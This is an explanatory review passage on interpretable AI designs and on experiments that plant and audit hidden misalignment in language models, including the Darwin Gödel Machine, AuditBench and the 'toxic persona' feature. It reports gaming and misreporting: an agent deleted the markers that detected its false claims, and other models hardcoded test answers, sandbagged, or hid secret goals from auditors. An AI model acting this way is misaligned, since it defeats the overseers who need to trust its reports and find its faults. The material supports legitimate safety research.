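Another test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Every sentence used for the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the gender of the second. Only the first method works on new sentences with two male or two female names. The full model got 81% of these right, so it must mostly have used the first method, but many of the circuits scored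 close to zero.

This is the same problem as the coin agent's, but here the tests fail to distinguish between two explanations rather than two goals. The post attributes this to the search method and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a dead end. Its method for switching off the rest of the network was also cruder than OpenAI's. OpenAI's method may give more faithful circuits, but they would contain about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

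In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time instead of choosing tasks in advance. They removed a weight, noted where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short Python function describing those places. They then restored the weight only in the places the function identified. The function passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and if restoring the weight everywhere else instead recovered no more than 25%.

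In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights passed the strictest test on text that the language model hadn't seen. In a sparse model trained on children's stories, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model of the same design. An older ordinary model, Pythia-70m, scored 0.4%. Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still had no short description that held up. Some may have a description that the test missed, and others may make sense only in groups.

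A less expensive approach limits how many neurons can respond at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block respond to each token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and then used them to guess which new passages would activate each one. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% of the time for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, compared with 50% for random guessing.

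The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons. But most of the sparse model's extra neurons are inactive at any moment, so it needs only about four times as much arithmetic in those blocks if the chip can skip inactive neurons. That is far less than 100 times as much. Korznikov and colleagues think larger models could limit the extra arithmetic in the same way, but they have shown this only for very small models, and they did not change the attention heads.

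### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a much larger model that makes only its last stage readable. Steerling-8B has 8.4 billion weights. Most of them belong to a transformer that is as opaque as any other. Just before the output, the model converts the transformer's internal state into scores for more than 33,000 concepts with names that people can understand. It also has an unnamed channel for anything these concepts don't cover and a small correction. The score for each possible next word is a sum:

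score = contribution of named concepts + unnamed part + correction

Suppose "ambulance" scores 3.1, with 2.0 from a concept for medical emergencies, 0.9 from the unnamed part and 0.2 from the correction. A reader can see exactly how much the concept contributed and can reduce it, but can't see how the transformer detected an emergency. A misaligned goal could also affect the output through the unnamed part.

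Guide Labs claims that this design carries a small penalty that doesn't grow with model size. Its evidence comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which compares two types of model trained with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing power that differed by a factor of up to 1,000. The concept layer makes up 4% of the weights in Steerling-8B, and the researchers expect that share to fall below 1% in the largest models. By their measures, larger models were also more interpretable.

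They describe the penalty as a fixed shift in the scaling exponents, the numbers that determine how fast results change with computing power. If these exponents govern the prediction error, a fixed shift means that a readable model needs a growing multiple of an ordinary model's computing power to match it as models grow. For example, suppose an ordinary model's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.050), where C is the computing power, and a readable model's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.049). If the ordinary model's computing power grew 10,000 times, that multiple would rise by about 20%. This is still far smaller than the penalty for weight sparsity.

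Madsen and colleagues also report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 7 × 10²² operations, or roughly a seventh of what DeepMind used for Gopher. The comparison with open models is weaker evidence of how much the concept layer reduces performance than the experiments with and without that layer, because the models also differ in their training text and in how they generate words. However, those experiments are hard for outsiders to repeat because Guide Labs released the model without its training code. These figures also leave out the work of building a system that labelled over a trillion tokens with concepts.

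In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether people can use Steerling-8B's concepts to correct its mistakes. They gave the model descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent help. It missed 85 of the 132 urgent cases written by a physician. They then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of emergency.

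The best setting fixed 17 of the missed cases but broke 25 of the correct ones, so the model now caught only 39. This setting turned the emergency concepts off, whereas someone going by their names would try turning them on. Turning off random concepts fixed 26 cases and broke 29. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

The design may not explain all of this. The February release was a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions. The concepts came from a general library covering web text, code and mathematics, and a program marked the answers by looking for keywords. Still, Basu and colleagues did better with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary opaque model. Adding a direction to its internal activity corrected 19 of the 79 cases it had missed and introduced errors in only four of the 65 it had gotten right.

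If this result holds up, Steerling-8B's low overhead is of little benefit. People who can't use a named concept to correct a model's mistake will also find it hard to use one to make the model more capable. A readable layer with low overhead might therefore do little to speed up capabilities or help alignment.

### Replacing the network with a program

Constructability, Gédéon and Segerie's plan for building AI out of reviewed code, goes further by replacing as much of the network as possible. Their prototype recognises one class of flower, mostly daisies. It follows a plan that a person can read, in which petals around a disk make a flower head, and a flower head helps to identify the flower. Small neural networks recognise the parts, so even this narrow prototype isn't all plain code.

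Their write-up gives its accuracy as 76%. An ordinary network with about 1,000 weights got 92%. A commenter quotes the write-up's accuracy sentence with 79%, but 76% is the better figure. The commenter was most likely quoting an earlier version, because the same comment asks about an apparent mix-up between "neurons" and "parameters" that isn't in the current text.

The prototype misclassified 24% of the test images and the ordinary network 8%, even though the prototype used several networks that were each nearly as large. Half of the images showed the flower, so guessing would have misclassified 50%. Gédéon and Segerie also had to sort the pieces of the training images by hand, because the models they wanted to use were too unreliable.

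This is very weak evidence about AGI. The prototype was a quick first attempt, so better engineers might close the gap. But even a perfect flower recogniser would only show that people can break one visual category into parts, not that they can do the same for general reasoning.

The chess program Stockfish is better evidence that readable code can keep improving. Its Elo rating rose by 780 points in ten years, or about 78 points a year, without the code getting longer (Gédéon and Segerie).

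Much of this came from trial and error. Volunteers proposed changes to the code, and a network of donated computers played thousands of games between the old and new versions to see which was better. Readable code made it easier to think of changes and make them, but people often couldn't tell from reading a change whether it would help.

In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the chess engine to judge positions, which raised its rating by roughly 80 to 100 points almost at once. In 2023, they removed the hand-written rules for judging positions altogether. The search through possible moves is still ordinary code, but a network now decides what counts as a good position, which is the part a person might most want to read. The developers gave up a readable version that was already far better than any human player in exchange for about a year's worth of improvement.

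Chess is also an unusually easy case. The rules fit on a page and every game ends in a clear result, so a program can test thousands of changes without anyone judging the outcome. Few of the tasks people would want an AGI to do have such simple rules and clear results.

### Symbolic systems that rewrite their own rules

Some researchers have designed AI systems to modify their own readable contents. Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University, Eric Nivel and colleagues built AERA, short for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. AERA starts with a small hand-written set of goals and rules. As it observes the world, it writes new rules about what leads to what. It can use a rule forwards to predict what will happen or backwards to work out what to do. It records how often each rule is right and drops those that fail.

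Suppose AERA observes one person say "take the bottle" and another then pick it up. It might write a rule that the first event leads to the second. If the same words are later followed by no action, it lowers its confidence in the rule or looks for a condition that explains the difference, such as whether the bottle was within reach. A person can read the rule and see why the system changed it.

In the best-known experiment, from about 2013, AERA watched two people hold television-style interviews about recycling. After around 20 hours, it could play either the interviewer or the guest, including the gestures and turn-taking, even though nobody had given it a grammar or a script. Later demonstrations have mostly involved simple tasks such as moving objects in a simulation.

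AERA mainly rewrites its knowledge. The program that creates and tests its rules stays the same, so what AERA learns about bottles doesn't make it better at writing rules in general. It therefore isn't a real test of whether readable code lets an AI improve its own intelligence faster and faster.

OpenCog Hyperon, led by Ben Goertzel, is meant to allow this deeper kind of change. Its programming language, MeTTa, stores programs in the same network of symbols as facts, so a program can look up and rewrite other programs or itself. The plan is to combine logical reasoning, evolved programs and neural networks. A 2023 paper mostly describes the design and how its parts should work together, and the developers released an early version of the software in 2024. So far, Hyperon is more a framework for building self-modifying systems than an example of a system that has made itself much more capable.

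Neither system has shown anything like the runaway improvement mishka described. But small teams built them with a tiny fraction of the money spent on language models. If readability helps only once a system is already quite intelligent, as Yudkowsky argued in 2002, these systems would be too weak to show the benefit.

### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests the idea with a much more intelligent system. It is named after the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Nobody can write such proofs for a useful AI, so in 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

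The DGM starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a fairly short Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. The researchers never change the model. Each round works as follows:

1. The DGM picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores but sometimes picks worse ones.
2. The chosen agent receives a suggestion for improving itself, based on records of tasks it failed.
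3. It edits its own Python code.
4. The DGM tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The DGM wrote itself tools for viewing selected lines of a file and for making small edits without replacing the whole file. It also learned to try several solutions and choose the best.

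The researchers also ran two controls on SWE-bench. In one, the original agent wrote every edit, so earlier improvements could not make the editing itself better. In the other, each new version replaced the one before, with no archive to go back to.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% |
| Best agent from the full DGM | 50% |
| Best agent when the original writes every edit | about 39% |
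| Best agent without an archive | about 23% |

The control with the original agent matters most for this dispute because only the difference between it and the full DGM comes from recursive self-improvement. The original agent achieved about 19 points of the 30-point gain without recursion, and better agents making better edits added about 11. With around 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 11-point difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so repeating the experiment many times would be expensive.

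The first agent was also quite weak. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple program its engineers wrote to give the model a command line and a file-editing tool. That figure covers all 500 tasks rather than a sample, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that the DGM mostly rediscovered what good engineers already knew how to do. The limit at around 50% may have come largely from the model, which the DGM couldn't change.

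The improvements carried over to other models. When the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agents, the first agent solved about 19% of the tasks and the best solved almost 60%. So an AI that improves the readable program around one model may also make the next model more useful as soon as it is released.

By May 2025, Anthropic was reporting about 73% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4, again with simple tools. This was about 24 points higher than seven months earlier, and most of the gain came from retraining the model, the part of the system that nobody can read.

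There is some evidence that the agent best at programming isn't always the best at improving agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a follow-up also from 2025, found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do. Solving software problems is apparently related to, but not the same as, the self-amplifying ability that Chalmers's argument requires.

The DGM supports mishka in one respect. Its archive is roughly what mishka had in mind, a population of AIs that change one another, and the agents could improve quickly because their code was easy to read and edit and nobody had to retrain anything. It also gives some support to the hope that people could follow the changes. When the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used, one version got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers the researchers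 used to detect the false claims. The researchers could see this because the DGM records every edit.

The trick was found because someone looked and because all of it was in the Python code. If the DGM had been able to retrain its language model, a similar trick could have been somewhere in billions of weights, where it would have been harder to find.

### Why cost limits both effects

Suppose a readable design needs c times as much computing power as an ordinary one, but people or AIs can improve it g times as efficiently because they can read it. A developer who cares only about capabilities should switch when g is greater than c. For weight-sparse transformers, c is at least 100, so g would have to be more than 100. For a concept layer, c may be close to 1, but Basu and colleagues' results suggest that g is close to 1 as well. In the DGM, c is 1 or less, because the readable program doesn't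 replace anything that a network was doing better. The DGM is the only one of these systems in which readability clearly helped an AI improve itself, and its readable part was a small program around an opaque model.

An expensive readable design accelerates capabilities very little, but it also protects people very little unless somebody makes developers adopt it. Suppose the design lowers the risk from each AGI that uses it by 90%, and the total risk is proportional to the number of AGIs. If the design is so expensive that only 2% of AGIs use it, the total risk falls by 1.8%. If governments make developers use it and 90% comply, the total risk falls by 81%.

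A rule requiring readable architectures would be hard to maintain. If they needed 100 times as much computing power, the rule would work much like a ban on the most powerful models, and anyone who broke it would gain a huge advantage. Developers who obeyed it would progress more slowly, which might give alignment researchers more time. But a limit on computing power could do the same without requiring a new architecture. If readable architectures needed only 5% more computing power, many developers might accept the rule, and some might adopt the design without one because it helped them find bugs.

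None of these experiments has produced a design that lets people read the whole system for 5% extra cost, which would matter far more for both alignment and capabilities. Steerling-8B adds little cost but leaves most of the model opaque. Weight-sparse transformers let people follow a few computations from beginning to end, but they cost more than any commercial developer would pay. If researchers lower that cost, the design will become both more useful for safety and more tempting to rivals.

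Even an expensive readable model can affect both alignment and capabilities if people learn about ordinary models from it, as they did from the bracket-counting mistake. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models alongside ordinary ones on narrow but important subjects such as deception. This would cost much less than replacing the ordinary models, and developers wouldn't have to give up any performance. Engineers could also use what they learned to build better opaque models, so readable models could speed up capabilities even if they are expensive.

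## Experiments in finding and repairing misalignment from the inside

Being able to read a system makes it safer only if it helps people find or repair faults they would have missed by testing it. To measure this, researchers plant a fault in an ordinary, opaque language model and check whether investigators who can examine its internals do better than investigators who can only talk to it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often each group succeeds.

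### A hidden objective and four teams

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) describes how Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a secret goal, then asked four teams who didn't know the goal to find it.

A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and its scores are usually biased. If it gives long answers higher scores, for example, the other model will learn to ramble. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would exploit such biases by doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if users didn't want it.

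They first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases as though scientists had discovered them in real reward models. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it on conversations in which an assistant exploited 47 of the biases, and finally trained it not to reveal the goal when people tried to get it out of the model. The finished model also exploited the other five biases, which were described in the documents but not exploited in the conversations. This is good evidence that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 separate habits.

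Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the goal within the three days allowed. The other team, which could only send messages and read the replies, failed.

The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers work out what each feature probably represents from the texts that activate it most.

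The three successful teams had the training data as well as white-box access, so the result doesn't show that white-box access made the difference. Someone who finds a document about reward models and chocolate in the training data has nearly solved the puzzle without knowing anything about what the network computes. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a 25% chance it would be the one without access.

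Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that doesn't involve looking inside the model. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training had taught it to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant, so the messages it wrote as the user could reveal the secret.

Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a later audit on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Their investigators couldn't reliably identify the sandbagging models from behaviour alone. Further training was the most reliable way to recover the hidden abilities, and a single correct demonstration was enough. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

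### Fifty-six models with secrets

Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and ran more than 11,000 audits.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then used two methods to train all the versions not to admit to their behaviour. One method only gave the model examples of keeping the behaviour secret. The other also penalised examples of revealing it, and worked better.

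The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
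| Writing the start of many replies for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. The five white-box tools helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained less strongly to hide it. On those targets, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets that hid their behaviour better, the agent did slightly worse with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

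Pushing a model towards honesty did harm because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, which the agent then spent its time investigating.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to white-box tools, though. The sparse autoencoder showed the agent which features were active on 50 fixed, general prompts, but the agent couldn't use it to inspect the model during a conversation of its own choosing. The best black-box tools took a hint from the agent and had another model write up to 100 new prompts. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques succeeded only about 35% of the time, no better than chat. So most of the black-box tools' advantage came from having another model write the prompts, and similar help might improve the white-box tools too.

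Looking inside a model did sometimes work much better than chatting with it. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

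In another case, the target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still failed. It asked general questions about coding and never checked for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that recognising evidence for a suspicion is easier than coming up with the right suspicion.

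Neither approach did well against the hardest targets, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger secrecy training. The average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real auditor would also have to work out which of the ten guesses was right, and whether there was a fault at all.

White-box methods do better when investigators can compare a model with an earlier version of itself. In a 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues, an agent that saw how a model's internal activity had changed was much better at inferring what the model had been trained on than agents that could only prompt it. Developers can use this advantage in practice because they always have the earlier version. But the changes in this study were small and specific, and such changes leave unusually clear traces.

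### The persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), OpenAI researchers used the same kind of comparison to study an unintended fault. Other researchers had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team also produced this effect by training on bad advice. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

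To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity and followed four steps:

1. They ran the original model and the misaligned models on 44 prompts and measured how much the activity of each feature had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that looked most promising, based on how much their activity had risen.
3. They turned each one up in the original model to see whether this made its answers malicious, and narrowed the list to the ten with the strongest effect. They also turned these ten down in the misaligned models.
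4. They read the texts in which the ten features were most active.

To turn a feature up or down, they changed the model's internal activity h at every token to

h + s × d

where d is the feature's direction and s is a positive or negative number. They limited s so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the misaligned versions' malicious answers. Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Training it on bad advice made it more likely to imitate a bad character, who gives bad advice and also does other bad things.

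The feature's activity also rose before tests detected a problem. Wang and colleagues mixed different amounts of bad data into the training set. When only 5% of the data was bad, the feature's activity rose substantially, while the model still scored zero on their test for misalignment. The test began to detect a problem at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This is probably the best evidence in this section that looking inside a model can reveal something that testing misses.

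The researchers already knew what to look for, however, because they had found the feature in models that were obviously misaligned. The feature perfectly separated the good and bad models in their experiments, but it probably wouldn't elsewhere. Suppose one training run in 50 goes wrong, and the feature flags 95% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 runs, it would flag 19 of the 20 bad runs and 49 of the 980 good ones, so about 72% of the warnings would be false. The feature would still be useful if the harm from releasing a bad model far outweighed the effort of checking the warnings.

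Repairing the model was easy and didn't require the feature. Wang and colleagues retrained the version that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time using secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although the advice was unrelated to insecure code.

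After 180 steps of repair, some bad behaviours still hadn't returned to their original levels on a wider set of tests. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health-advice model had apparently stopped acting like a villain without fully unlearning the insecure coding that started the problem, so testing only for malicious answers would have missed what remained.

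Later work mostly supports the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before anyone has trained the model to misbehave, which makes them more likely to be a cause and not just a symptom. It also compares the effect of changing these directions with that of changing random ones, a check that some earlier evidence lacked.

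*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studied several models and found that most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment. Many concerned things like prompt structure. But the same meaningful groups kept appearing. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusing requests and showing empathy became less active. An investigator who didn't already suspect a change of character would have had to pick these out from many irrelevant changes.

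### Repair by trial and error

Perhaps nobody needs to locate the fault in a model if a few hundred good examples can repair it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something close to this idea on ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

They set up teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read the literature, proposed ways of retraining a small model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on several tests:

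(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each test, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall.

The best methods improved results on all ten problems and did better than the untrained models on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea, though the humans had at most eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

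Some of the methods did use knowledge of the model's internals. Of 1,601 proposals, 24% used activation steering, which adds or removes a direction in the model's activations. OpenAI had used this method on the toxic persona. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Interpretability researchers discovered this direction in 2024.

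The winning method for sycophancy also used steering. It pushed a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then trained the model to imitate the copy. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some techniques forbidden, which gives a rough idea of how much steering added:

| What the agents could use against sycophancy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
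| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching the word probabilities of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any technique, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement was possible without steering. The last step added 7.7 percentage points, but it allowed several other techniques besides steering, and each figure comes from a single search. In another comparison with the same system, repeated searches differed by more than this. The benefit from internal knowledge could therefore be moderate or close to zero.

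Ordinary fine-tuning worked best for repairing deception, closing 82% of the gap. The small model being repaired would state a fact correctly but go along with a false version when pressed. The agent built pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true. One document might say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, which the model had to correct, while its pair said Canberra, which the model had to accept. This taught the model to contradict only false statements rather than everything.

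Even this method drew on interpretability research. The agent adjusted only the attention layers to avoid changing the model's stored facts, which earlier research suggested are mainly in other layers. But it didn't examine the target model to find out where the deception came from, and nobody tested whether adjusting only the attention layers mattered.

In the experiment closest to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They let Sonnet 5 change only the training data, so it couldn't have used the model's internals. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

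These results count against the claim that people can't repair misalignment without understanding it. For known faults that tests can measure, trial and error often works. But the repairs may be shallower than they appear from the scores. The deception method closed 82% of the gap on the tests the agents were optimizing for, but in longer conversations with an AI auditor, the model's deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Another team of agents optimized for a single test of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on a second, and made the model worse on a third.

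That is the coin agent's problem again, and here several varied tests largely solved it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests would help much less with a fault nobody had thought to test for, because without a test the agents have nothing to improve. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

Such a difference would affect whether interpretability helps capabilities or alignment more. An agent of this kind costs about $4 an hour, and developers can use similar agents to make models more capable by trial and error. As these agents get cheaper, developers have less need to understand a model to improve its scores. Alignment researchers can also use them to repair faults they can measure, but they need another way to tell whether a repair has worked on a hidden fault. Understanding models may therefore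 become relatively more valuable for alignment, provided that it reveals hidden faults.

### Features that don't beat simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. One might expect a method that relies on meaningful features to handle unfamiliar cases well, because "asking for help with a crime" should mean the same thing in any wording.

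They compared it with a linear probe, which is about the simplest way to use a model's internal activity. A probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ > threshold

Training sets the probe's weights from labelled examples, and nobody has to know what any of them mean. The probe did better than the sparse autoencoder. The team decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it didn't consider them useless.

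The experiment shows that access to a model's internals can be useful even when nobody understands them. It doesn't favour behavioural testing, because the probe needs white-box access too. The case for interpretable architectures is that understanding adds something beyond access, but in this experiment trying to understand the internals made the detector worse.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of classification tasks. Sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods didn't consistently improve performance. They also helped find mislabelled data and misleading patterns, but simpler methods did about as well when the researchers tried them.

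Sparse autoencoders may also miss most of what is in a model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activity from features they had chosen, so they knew which ones the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. If a real model had 20 features connected with a hidden goal, and a sparse autoencoder had an independent 9% chance of finding each, it would find at least one about 85% of the time. That might be enough to raise suspicion, but not to show that a repair had removed all 20. Real features may be easier or harder to recover than artificial ones.

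Other groups have successfully used sparse autoencoders to remove bias from classifiers and to find undesirable features in a model trained on people's preferences. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out that each of these studies looked closely at one example, and that they varied in how carefully they tested simpler alternatives. Wang and colleagues, however, made progress faster with a sparse autoencoder than with simpler ways of analysing the model's activity.

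These findings can be reconciled. If people already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, a probe is usually enough. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when they don't know what has changed, because it gives them a list of possibilities to check. Finding an unknown fault falls into this second category, and it is also the hardest task to evaluate. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that a future form of sparse autoencoder could still be especially useful for understanding and controlling networks, even if current ones aren't.

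### When two explanations disagree

An explanation of a model's internals can also be wrong or incomplete. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that nobody could compare them directly because their methods were inconsistent.

Suppose one component of a network always outputs a number close to 5, and later components rely on it. One team tests the component's importance by setting its output to 0. The behaviour being studied disappears, so they conclude that the component is essential. Another team sets the output to its average value, 5. Nothing changes, so they conclude that the component does nothing. Both experiments are correct, but the conclusions are misleading because the component provides a constant that later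 parts depend on, while carrying no information about the particular input.

A mistake like this usually does little harm when an engineer is trying to improve a network, because the test scores don't improve and the engineer tries something else. It is much more serious for someone trying to show that a model has no hidden goal, because good scores can't reveal the mistake. Partial and unreliable understanding may therefore help capabilities more than it helps alignment, even if complete understanding would help both.

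Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results, and revise them at any time. They also want systems that record which claims depend on which arguments, so people can see which other claims are in doubt when one finding fails. They argue that without something like this, people responsible for medical AI or self-driving cars can't rely on interpretability findings.

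### What carries over to readable designs

The failures of sparse autoencoders are mostly irrelevant to a program whose parts engineers named, because nobody has to recover a variable called "target" from a mixture of signals. But the failures are relevant wherever a readable system contains something it learned, such as Mayer's world model or the language model inside an agent. Researchers would have to guess what Byrnes's "ENTITY 92852384" stands for by looking at when the system uses it, which is very similar to interpreting a feature.

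The agent that saw features about programming problems had a plain-English clue about the right subject, but it never checked for cheating. An auditor reading millions of lines of clear code or looking through Steerling-8B's named concepts would face the same problem, because they would also need to suspect the right thing. A better auditor might have followed up the clue, and models much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available, so this problem may shrink faster than the problem of opacity.

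Planted faults could make the white-box results look either too good or too bad. Researchers usually add them in a short burst of training, which leaves clearer traces than a goal that developed gradually over all of training. But researchers deliberately trained many of these models to keep their secrets, and a naturally misaligned model might not hide its goals as well. In a readable system, a planted fault might be one suspicious line, while a natural one could come from many reasonable parts interacting, like the two booksellers' pricing programs.

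For a more direct test, researchers could plant the same fault in a readable model and an opaque one of similar ability, then assign several teams to each model, with equal time and training data, to find and repair it. Madsen and colleagues have most of what they would need, since they have already trained comparable models with and without a layer of named concepts. Each team could also try to improve its model at some ordinary task. That would measure how readability affects both repair and capabilities in the same systems, which none of the experiments so far has done.

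## What is speeding up AI now, and how readable deployed agents are

AI is improving quickly even though nobody can read the networks it runs on or understands them well enough to write one by hand. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

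So opacity hasn't stopped progress, but it may have slowed it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments. If engineers could tell whether a design would work by reading it, they could skip some of those experiments.

Developers have begun publishing figures on what AI systems contribute to this research. These give some idea of which jobs are getting faster and whether any of those jobs depend on looking inside a model.

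### How much of the research AI systems do

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been under 1% in February. Here, "led" means that Claude did most of the work while a person supervised.

*Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) explains how Anthropic got the figure. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and picked out about 15,000 research activities. A second investigated how people and AI had carried out each one. A third rated the AI's contribution on a six-level scale, from none to full autonomy, and gave no activity the top rating.

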